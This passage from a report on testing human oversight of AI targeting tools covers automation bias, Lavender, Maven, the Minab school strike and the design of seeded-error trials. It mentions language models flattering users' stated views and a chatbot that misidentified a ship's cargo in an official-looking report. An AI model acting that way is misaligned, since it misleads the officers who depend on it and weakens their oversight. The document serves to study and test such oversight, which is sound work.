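As a system becomes more reliable, its users have fewer reasons to check it and less practice in finding its mistakes. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators are aware of the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. In a 2007 laboratory study, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people monitored a system less effectively as its reliability rose.

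The rate of errors that get through is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. A more accurate system can therefore be less safe if people miss a large enough share of its errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and officers catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. An improved model makes only 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, but officers trust it more and catch only 25, so 25 get through. More errors get through because the share that officers miss has risen from 20% to 50%, which outweighs the halving of the error rate.

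If a third version makes ten errors per thousand recommendations and officers catch two, only eight get through. This is the safest of the three arrangements, and the first model's tendency to keep people alert is not a good enough reason to prefer it. But officers now catch two errors instead of 80. Because the human check contributes so little, a government that fields the third version should base its case for safety on the model.

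Rare errors also give people almost nothing to learn from. The slides describe an automation failure that occurs in 0.1% of cases across all users and that the typical user never encounters. At that error rate, an officer who reviews 20 recommendations a day would see a wrong one about every 50 working days, perhaps without recognising it. A trial with 200 unaltered recommendations would have about an 82% chance of containing no errors, so evaluators deliberately add wrong ones.

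### Routine approval and the second signature

When people have more to review than they can examine properly, they have to decide what to skip. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-scale example. Experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrating on borderline cases and, less helpfully, choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

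The workshops were about designing an interface and did not measure how many errors people miss at that speed. They do suggest that reviewers under pressure decide for themselves how to sample, sometimes in ways that suit them better than the task. Reviewers in a headquarters might choose to check a clear image of a tank in an empty field, much as an exam marker might choose an enjoyable answer.

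Quotas also give officers a reason not to find problems. If an officer must clear 40 targets in a shift and each query takes 15 minutes, four queries use up an hour. An officer who raises none finishes on time and appears efficient. Over many shifts, approval can become the default, so that officers have to justify only their refusals. A tester can look for review times that barely vary, or for refusals that disappear towards the end of a shift.

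Adding a second reviewer can help little if the reviewers rely on each other. Two people who each independently catch 60% of errors together catch 84%. But if relying on each other lowers each person's rate to 40%, together they catch 64%, hardly more than one careful person would alone. They may catch even fewer if the second reviewer sees the first's approval and looks only for problems that the first would also have noticed.

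In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with two-person crews and found that the crews did no better. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so their attention was divided, as it is for most people in a real headquarters. Neither an instruction to verify the aid's advice nor the word "Verify" beside each message made a measurable difference, but explicit training about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed.

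People tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Teams can also fail when everyone works hard, because the person who notices a problem may not be the person who decides. Evaluators can test for this by giving a vital fact to an analyst and checking whether it reaches the officer who approves the strike.

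### What language models add

Most of this research concerned aids that raised alarms, displayed measurements or proposed one of a few actions. A language model can write a whole intelligence assessment, which creates three further problems for the person checking it.

An AI model writes fluently whether or not what it writes is true. An unsure analyst may hesitate or write an awkward paragraph, and an experienced superior learns to notice this. But a model can describe a nonexistent missile brigade as confidently as a real one.

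A model can also guess when it does not know, instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 factual questions correctly. Of the remaining 30, the first answers 18 wrongly and declines 12, while the second answers one wrongly and declines 29. A buyer who compares only the number of correct answers would rate the two equally, but the difference matters greatly to an officer who cannot check each answer.

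A written summary can also hide where its claims came from. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, interviewed Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, after an AI-assisted report falsely identified the cargo of a Chinese ship. Schneider said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of where the data came from. If a summary combines three reports that repeat one informant's claim, a reader may count them as three independent sources. Evaluators can build this case and ask an officer how many sources support the conclusion.

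The third problem is that an officer's suspicion may shape the machine's answer, which the officer then takes as independent confirmation. This differs from ordinary anchoring, in which the machine's first answer influences the officer. An officer who asks "What evidence shows that the convoy is carrying missiles?" may get a different answer from one who asks what the convoy is carrying. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading assistants of the time tended to tailor their answers to users' stated views. Newer models may do this less, so evaluators should test the model they intend to field. They can give it the same evidence with differently slanted questions and check whether its conclusion changes.

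### Are these faults of individuals?

Experiments give some support to the view that an officer who approves a wrong target was careless. In Skitka's first study, students with the same aid and the same instructions behaved very differently. One student followed none of the aid's six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all six. Individual differences in skill, motivation or temperament evidently mattered.

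But conditions had large effects on average performance. Students from the same pool missed far more of the same events when they had an aid, and complacency mostly disappeared when people had only one thing to monitor. A chance difference in how many careless people each group contained is unlikely to explain either result.

Organisations set many of the conditions that make oversight fail. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that automation bias is more likely when an organisation's goals do not match its policies on how people use a system. This happens, for example, when a headquarters asks for careful review but rewards speed. In other cases, overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls an illusion of control. A more conscientious officer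 in that position would feel worse about the outcome but be no more able to prevent it.

The extent to which missed errors have personal or organisational causes can differ between headquarters, and a trial can estimate it. Evaluators can first bring in a different team while keeping the workload and procedures fixed. If the new team misses about as many errors, replacing or reprimanding the original officers would achieve little. Evaluators can then give the original team half as many recommendations per hour, or remove the quota, and see how many more errors it catches.

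## Accidents and near misses that supply test scenarios

Laboratory experiments usually isolate one failure, whereas in real accidents several tend to occur together. Evaluators can take a scene from an accident, change the names and places so that operators do not recognise it, and test whether another crew does better. The five cases here involve a warship, a missile battery, a list of suspected militants, a target database and an intelligence report. Official inquiries examined the two oldest in detail. Accounts of the other three depend largely on anonymous officials and soldiers, but a scenario based on them can be useful even if some of the reported details are wrong.

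### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, had the data tapes from Aegis, the combat system that linked the ship's radar to its weapons. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. It was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired. But crew members in the combat information centre had reported that it was descending and gaining speed, and one operator had reported a military code. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it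 picked up a reply from a different aircraft.

The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat, while he was also directing a gun battle. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, but the reports of a descending fighter continued. The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event unconsciously distort new information to fit it.

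O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that the ship had almost no AI and that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. That explanation is fair, but the display made the error easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. An operator had to read it as a number on a small display and compare it with earlier readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Later analysts also pointed out that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and that the old number was reassigned to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

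The system had the correct altitude, but nobody got it to the captain in a form he could use. Automation bias describes this accident poorly, since the crew would have done better to rely on the system.

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers put ships' teams through simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft, tested displays that showed the evidence for and against hostile intent, and trained team members to correct each other.

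Evaluators could build a similar scene for a present-day crew. The briefing leads the crew to expect an attack, a second emergency occupies the commander, and an actor on the team confidently announces an identification that the raw data show is wrong. The evaluators record who checks the altitude, whether that person checks it twice, and whether the correction reaches the commander before the decision.

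Some runs have to contain a real attacker, because a crew that never fired at anything would get a perfect score in a trial with only airliners. Fourteen months before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, the USS Stark, did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft that hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

In 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries acted on wrong data, unlike the Vincennes crew, which had acted against correct data. On 23 March, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, and the crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after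 the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar without hurting anyone.

The wrong label also created the time pressure, because a crew that believes a missile is diving at its own radar has only seconds to act, whereas it might have minutes to make enquiries about an unidentified aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the system would have reclassified it. The board also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had spent too little time on identifying false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had limited access to wider information about what was in the air.

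The second shooting involved a further mistake. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes that a commander who saw an apparent ballistic missile ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order them to fire. A battery was in automatic mode, so making its launchers ready was enough to release the missiles. The people in charge thought the battery needed their approval to fire, when at best they could supervise it and intervene to stop it.

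In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a success, but found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which the war did not involve. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, crews would have seen about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Crews that fired at everything labelled a missile would have been wrong about half the time. Not every flight passed near a Patriot battery, so the real proportion would have differed.

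The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who investigated the shootings for the Army, thought more control alone would not be enough. The Army had turned operators into supervisors of an automated system but still trained them mainly in routine drills. He also found that earlier tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft, but the problem had not been adequately corrected.

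A trial based on these shootings would need hours of almost entirely friendly traffic, followed by an aircraft that the display labels as a missile. One clue available to the crew, such as the aircraft's speed or its position in a return corridor, would contradict the label. Evaluators could also pause the exercise and ask each crew member what the system will do if nobody touches it for the next ten seconds. Anyone who answers wrongly does not know whether the system needs approval to fire. Evaluators who only counted correct decisions would miss this if the crew was lucky.

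### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli system Lavender assessed people instead of aircraft. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an account by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They also said the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described 20-second reviews that served mainly to confirm that the target was male.

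If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The sources said that the software sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. The reported check, which was to confirm that the target was male, would have caught few of these mistakes because it exposes one only if the target is a woman. An officer could spend ten minutes on this check instead of 20 seconds and still approve every man the software had confused with somebody else.

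The Israeli army denied the account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist, and that the software in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Later reporting also disputes that such hurried review was the general practice. Soldiers interviewed for a December 2024 Washington Post investigation said the rules required intelligence from human analysts to corroborate the software's output, though commanders had relaxed these rules during the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops had attacked without any corroboration. Practice may have differed between units, and a 20-second review may in some cases have been the last step after longer work by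 others. The database's existence is undisputed, but accounts of its exact function, its error rate and the usual length of a review are allegations. The army's approval logs could resolve much of this, but it has not published them.

The case is useful to testers because the check was poorly suited to catching the errors. Testers can give reviewers fictional files with several kinds of wrong identification, such as a shared name, a second-hand phone or a civilian job with a militant organisation. They can compare how many errors of each kind reviewers catch with the standard check and with a longer one. If reviewers miss every error involving a second-hand phone even when given more time, the headquarters needs a different check.

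### How Maven turns sensor data into a proposed strike

Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. The system's main contractor is Palantir, a data company. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the military uses the software to find and strike targets. The software combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other material on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts can confirm or correct the label. When a user selects a target,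 an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

Targets can also come from old files. Defense One (2026) describes how Maven cross-references public information with secret sources, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, to identify potential targets. An outdated entry can enter the process even if no camera has recently misidentified anything.

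The role of language models is less certain. CSIS says they help analysts ask questions in ordinary language and find patterns across thousands of detections. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. However, Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls a press account of Claude's role inaccurate.

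The reported gains in speed are large. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

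These figures measure output more than accuracy. Analysts who no longer have to gather data could spend that time checking targets, but commanders can also use it to strike more of them. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, although the software has changed a great deal since then. A cell of 20 people is also far less likely than one of 2,000 to include someone who knows that a building has changed hands.

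There is also little evidence that Maven protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after the military introduced AI targeting. This counts against claims that the software had already made strikes safer, but it does not show that the software caused the rise, because other things may have changed in the same years.

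### The school in Minab

One of the sites hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The evidence of outdated intelligence is strong. The school's site had once been part of an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A New York Times analysis of images found that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Gizmodo reported that colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, adds that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not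 linked to the official target database, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its record in the database.

Lack of time does not obviously explain this error, in contrast with the Patriot shootings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former military leaders who thought the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the military had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An optional process called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone started it for this target. Nobody has published how long any reviewer spent on the file, and a reviewer with 1,000 targets to refresh may have had little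 time for each.

The role of AI is harder to establish. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, while Semafor's sources blame people. Both could be true if Maven recommended a target that people had wrongly left on a list. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, says Pentagon investigators attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

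If both statements are accurate, the staff relied on a check that the supplier did not believe it had promised. This is diffusion of responsibility between people and software. Evaluators could have discovered it before the war with a short questionnaire asking the analysts, the commander, the military lawyers and the supplier who confirms that the images of a target are recent. If the answers differed, it might be that nobody was confirming this.

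*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Accounts of what investigators concluded therefore come from leaks, but the physical evidence that the site was a school is public.

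Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have nevertheless made dozens of changes to the software, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error that one headquarters notices could reappear at another.

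Reviewers may also stop checking entries that Maven's new flags don't mark. Suppose that 20 entries in a list of 1,000 are outdated and Maven flags 15 of them. If reviewers used to find 40% of outdated entries unaided and check the unflagged ones as carefully as before, they will find two of the remaining five and miss three. If they assume that unflagged entries are current, they will miss all five. Both results are better than the 12 they missed before Maven had flags, but only a trial can show which to expect.

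Such a trial could use a target file whose database entry is ten years old. A second system or a public map would contain evidence of the building's present use. Evaluators would observe whether anyone looks there, with and without the new flags, and whether the finding reaches the person who approves the strike. They could also vary whether the approval screen shows the date of the latest image, an easy change that might matter more than another hour of review.

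Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing tasks. There were also fewer staff left whose job was to challenge such assumptions. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping the presence of civilians before attacks. The programme's staff might have caught this entry, though no one can know whether they would have.

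### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

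*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the format of a standard intelligence report, so readers had no obvious sign that its central claim came from a chatbot.

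The operation stopped only after officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's mistake. CNN's account does not establish what prompted them to do so, or how much time remained before the boarding was due to begin. Human oversight caught the mistake, but only after several people had passed on or acted on a claim that nobody had traced to its source. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship may have prompted scrutiny that a less dramatic report would not have received.

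CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The outline is credible because several of them described it, but the claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Like the false alarms in nuclear warning systems, the incident involved a nuclear-related decision, since officials were about to use force based on intelligence about nuclear weapons.

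Evaluators can reproduce this case cheaply because it needs no radar or simulator. They can insert a polished report with an unsupported claim into an exercise and follow it from desk to desk. They should record when somebody first asks for the original evidence, because it matters a great deal whether that happens before the report circulates, before aircraft take off or during the boarding. In a second version, the same claim arrives as a raw chatbot answer. If readers question the raw answer but accept the formatted report, the format is misleading them, and a label showing where each claim came from might help.

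### Separating errors of data from errors of oversight

In most of these cases wrong information reached people who then failed to question it, but the balance between the two differs.

| Case | Error in the data | Failure of oversight | Uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The radar track was correct, but a military code probably came from another aircraft | The crew reported a descent that the data contradicted | Why crew members thought the aircraft was descending |
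| Patriot | Software classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Crews trusted the label, and in one case misjudged the firing mode | Why the Tornado did not answer the identification signal |
| Lavender | Software reportedly marked the wrong person in 10% of cases | Officers reportedly made a check that could expose few of the mistakes | What the system does and how long reviews usually took |
| Minab | The target database listed a school as a military site | Reviewers did not correct the entry, and some staff expected Maven to flag it | Whether anyone vetted the target, and what Maven contributed |
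| Chinese ship | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Staff circulated and acted on the claim before tracing its source | What the ship carried, and what prompted the late check |

One way to distinguish a data failure from an oversight failure is to ask whether a competent person in the same post, with the same screen and time, could have found the error. If an officer at Central Command had no access to the 2019 note or a recent image of the school, a more attentive officer would probably have approved the same strike. In that case, the fix would have to come from whoever maintains the database. If the officer could easily have opened a recent image, oversight failed as well.

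The published evidence is not enough to answer that question for Minab, but evaluators can answer it for a current headquarters by running a trial. They give one group of reviewers an incorrect target file and access to evidence that contradicts it, and give another group the same file without that access. If 70% of reviewers reject the target with access to the evidence and 10% reject it without, reviewers are using the evidence, and the headquarters should concentrate on getting more of it to them. If the figures are 15% and 10%, better data would change little until reviewers have the time, training or incentive to look at it.

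Famous accidents are a biased sample of errors, because journalists and inquiries investigate disasters, while an error that an alert sergeant corrects in half a minute goes unrecorded. Lewis considers the biggest risk to be that nobody checks the result of an operation afterwards. A headquarters that logs the errors its staff catch and those it discovers after a strike would have test scenarios that fit its equipment and workload much better than a 1988 cruiser accident does.

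## Designing a trial with operators

Evaluators can base a trial scenario on an accident, but they still have to decide who faces it, how often and under what conditions. For example, officers at a headquarters might sometimes approve strikes based on outdated files. Their staff propose showing the date of the latest image on the approval screen, and expect this to cut the share of outdated files that officers miss from 30% to 10%. A badly designed trial could easily fail to detect an improvement of that size, or find one that does not exist.

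### Analysing the task

Evaluators first watch the real work and record who opens each file, which sources that person can consult, who decides and what happens after a refusal. The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 on operational tests of AI (DoD, 2024) similarly instructs testers to establish what the system and its users are meant to do, how they do it and what might stop them. Evaluators need to observe the work because the written procedure may not match it. For example, the procedure may call for a separate review of every file, while operators on a busy shift approve files in batches of ten. A trial based on the procedure would then test separate reviews that operators don't carry out.

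For each step, evaluators list the errors that could occur and the clue that would reveal each one. This sometimes shows that the approving officer is the wrong person to test. For example, if an analyst condenses every file to one page and leaves out the images, only the analyst can notice that the images are old. In that case, a trial that tested only officers would record failures they could not have avoided.

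### Choosing participants

Participants should resemble the eventual users in rank, training and fatigue. In April 2024, the Pentagon's AI office published a framework for testing people with AI systems. According to the summary in DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), evaluators should use representative troops to judge the quality of training, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews (teams picked for their skill). An engineer who built the software knows about weaknesses that an ordinary officer may not.

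Rank matters because a major may overrule a recommendation that a lieutenant would refer to a superior. Participants should get the same training the unit will receive, even if that is a single afternoon. They also need some ordinary experience with the system. Someone who first saw it that morning has had no time to become complacent, and will probably check more carefully than a colleague who has used it without incident for six months.

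Trials can easily leave out fatigue, because evaluators prefer to work in the daytime and volunteers arrive rested. If officers normally work 12-hour nights, a trial at ten in the morning measures them at their best. Evaluators can run half the sessions in the last two hours of a real shift and assign officers to the early or late sessions at random, so that the most motivated officers do not all choose the same slot.

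Students are cheaper and more plentiful than targeting officers. They are useful for finding confusing instructions and faulty scenarios, and perhaps for comparing two screen layouts. But they lack the knowledge that helps an officer recognise a suspicious file and the habits that might lead the officer to approve it without proper checks, so their miss rate is a poor estimate of the miss rate at the headquarters.

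### Desktop task, simulator or exercise

| Setting | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop task, with files on an ordinary computer | Many operators can each face many errors at low cost | No radio traffic, colleagues or commander |
| Simulator | Evaluators can repeat a realistic workload almost exactly | Simulator hours are scarce, so few crews take part |
| Military exercise | Real teams pass information up a real chain of command | Few errors fit in, and no two runs are alike |

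*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-simulator trial that shows how much preparation the middle option takes. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on missions to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They had ten minutes of free flying and ten minutes of mission practice, then sat quietly for five minutes while sensors recorded their resting state. They then made six flights, two without assistance, two with a simple autopilot and two with an AI that recommended when it should take over. The mission stayed the same, but the researchers changed map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies so that participants could not simply repeat their earlier flights.

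In the pilot results, average performance rose from 64% without assistance to 89% with the AI, and missed strikes fell from 33% to 8%. However, each round of three flights began without assistance and ended with the AI, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Starting half the participants with the AI would have helped separate the two effects. The protocol also includes no planted errors, so the results show how useful the AI is when it works but provide little evidence of what pilots do when it is wrong.

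Evaluators can combine settings, using a desktop task to estimate how often officers miss an outdated file and then an exercise to see whether an officer who notices one manages to stop the strike. The AI office's framework also recommends free play, in which participants act as they see fit, because some problems appear only when people and systems interact in unscripted ways.

### What to compare

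Answering the headquarters' question about image dates takes only two groups, one using the new screen and one using the old. Understanding why officers miss errors takes more comparisons.

In the first condition, officers review the same files without any recommendation, which shows how many of the errors they can find unaided. In the second, evaluators run the system alone on those files, which takes almost no effort. In the third, officers and the system work together. In the fourth, officers see the same recommendations in the same words but believe they come from a human analyst.

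Suppose officers miss 12% of the outdated files without a recommendation, 30% when the recommendation comes from the AI and 28% when it appears to come from an analyst. Most of the additional misses would then come from receiving advice at all, and training officers to distrust software would address the wrong problem. If the analyst figure were 14%, the officers would be trusting the software more than they trust a colleague. This comparison requires evaluators to mislead participants, so they need ethical approval beforehand and should explain the deception afterwards.

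Giving every group ten minutes per file isolates the effect of the software's advice. But if the headquarters intends to use the software to review three times as many targets, evaluators should also test the software group at that faster pace, because operators will no longer work at the slower pace once the software is in use.

### Why separate results do not predict the pair's

The officer and the software need to be tested together because the officer using the software can do better than both would alone, or worse than both. Suppose the officer is right on 80 files in 100 and the software on 90, and they make their mistakes on different files. Both are right on 70 files, and they disagree on the other 30. An officer who always recognised the correct answer would get all 100 right, while one who always chose the wrong one would get only 70.

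Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, examined the problem in a simulation based on an Army-sponsored challenge run by the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university-affiliated centre that works for the Pentagon. An unmanned vehicle has to cross a minefield while a drone scans the roads ahead. A person or an AI judges whether each road is clear, and a person or an AI chooses the detour if it is not. The researchers compared several ways of dividing this work with two baselines, in which the person or the AI judged every road alone. They found that the combined systems "don't fall between expected bounding cases", which here are the two baselines.

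Their later article in INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), a magazine for systems engineers, tested 21 arrangements with 5,000 runs in each environment. The simulated person was right 75–85% of the time on grassy ground, against 65–75% for the AI, but the AI did better on sand. To represent fatigue, the person became slightly less accurate and slightly more likely to accept the AI's answer after each decision. On larger maps, risk increased most when the person worked alone or approved the AI's judgements. One arrangement gave each type of terrain to whichever of the two was better at it. It performed well on larger maps but lost its advantage when the map had only one type of terrain, because there was nothing to divide between them.

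The people in this simulation are sets of assumptions, including the fatigue that made human approval deteriorate, so the study cannot predict how many mines a real crew would hit. It does show that changing the division of work can change the outcome even if the person's skill and the AI's accuracy stay the same. The INCOSE article cites supporting evidence from outside the simulation, a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI working alone detected fake reviews better than people alone or people with the AI. With the same arrangement, people and AI together classified birds better than either did alone.

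Simulation can still help decide what to test without taking up officers' time. Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* (2026), recommends using such models to choose which arrangements to test with people. A headquarters with six possible workflows could simulate all six, then run trials with its officers on the two most promising.

### Planting wrong recommendations

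Because real errors are rare, evaluators plant wrong recommendations, known as seeded errors, in the trial to see whether operators catch them. The best source of these is the system's own record of mistakes. If it confuses delivery vans with military vehicles in snow, evaluators can use images of delivery vans in snow. A mistake the system would never make, such as labelling a lake as a tank, mainly tests whether operators are paying attention.

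Before the trial, several experts should review each seeded error with plenty of time and the same sources that the officers will have. If the experts cannot find an error, an officer's failure to find it would reflect the data rather than the quality of oversight. The trial should also pair each error with a similar recommendation that is sound. If every outdated file shows a building near a school, officers may learn to reject anything near a school and appear to be checking dates when they are not. Some errors should be omissions, such as a launcher the system failed to flag, because officers who see only wrongly flagged targets have no reason to look beyond the system's list.

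The DoD manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Evaluators should keep seeded errors secret for the same reason, since a supplier who knew them could tune the software or the training course to match. They also need several versions of the files, because officers talk to each other. In an exercise on live equipment, they have to tag every false entry and remove it afterwards, or an invented missile site may end up in a real database.

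The hardest choice is how often the system's recommendations should be wrong. An officer who finds three wrong recommendations in the first ten will check the eleventh carefully, even if he or she wouldn't on a normal night. But rare errors make the trial long. If each officer is to encounter five errors and each file takes five minutes, an error rate of 25% requires 20 files and less than two hours. A rate of 5% requires 100 files and more than eight hours, and a rate of 1% requires 500 files and about 42 hours, which is a full working week.

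One compromise is to start with a long run of sound recommendations, so that officers settle into their usual habits before the first error. Evaluators can also give some groups a 5% error rate and others 20%. If both miss about the same share of errors, the cheaper, denser trial is probably good enough. If the 5% group misses far more, the denser trial overstates how well officers catch errors. Evaluators can also plant errors in ordinary training work over several weeks. An officer who reviews 20 files a day would get through 500 in 25 working days, with one error about every five days. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons on to X-rays of real bags.

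Evaluators should tell officers that the system, like any other, can be wrong, but not how often or when. Officers who weren't told this would trust the system more than a properly trained crew would. But if evaluators announced that they had planted five errors, the officers would spend the trial trying to find all five.

### How many operators a trial needs

Even if the new screen made no difference, one group of officers would probably miss a few more errors than the other by luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of mistaking luck for a real difference. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

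For miss rates of 30% and 10%, a standard formula gives the number of seeded errors in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference evaluators want to detect. Because of that square, detecting a small difference requires a much larger sample.

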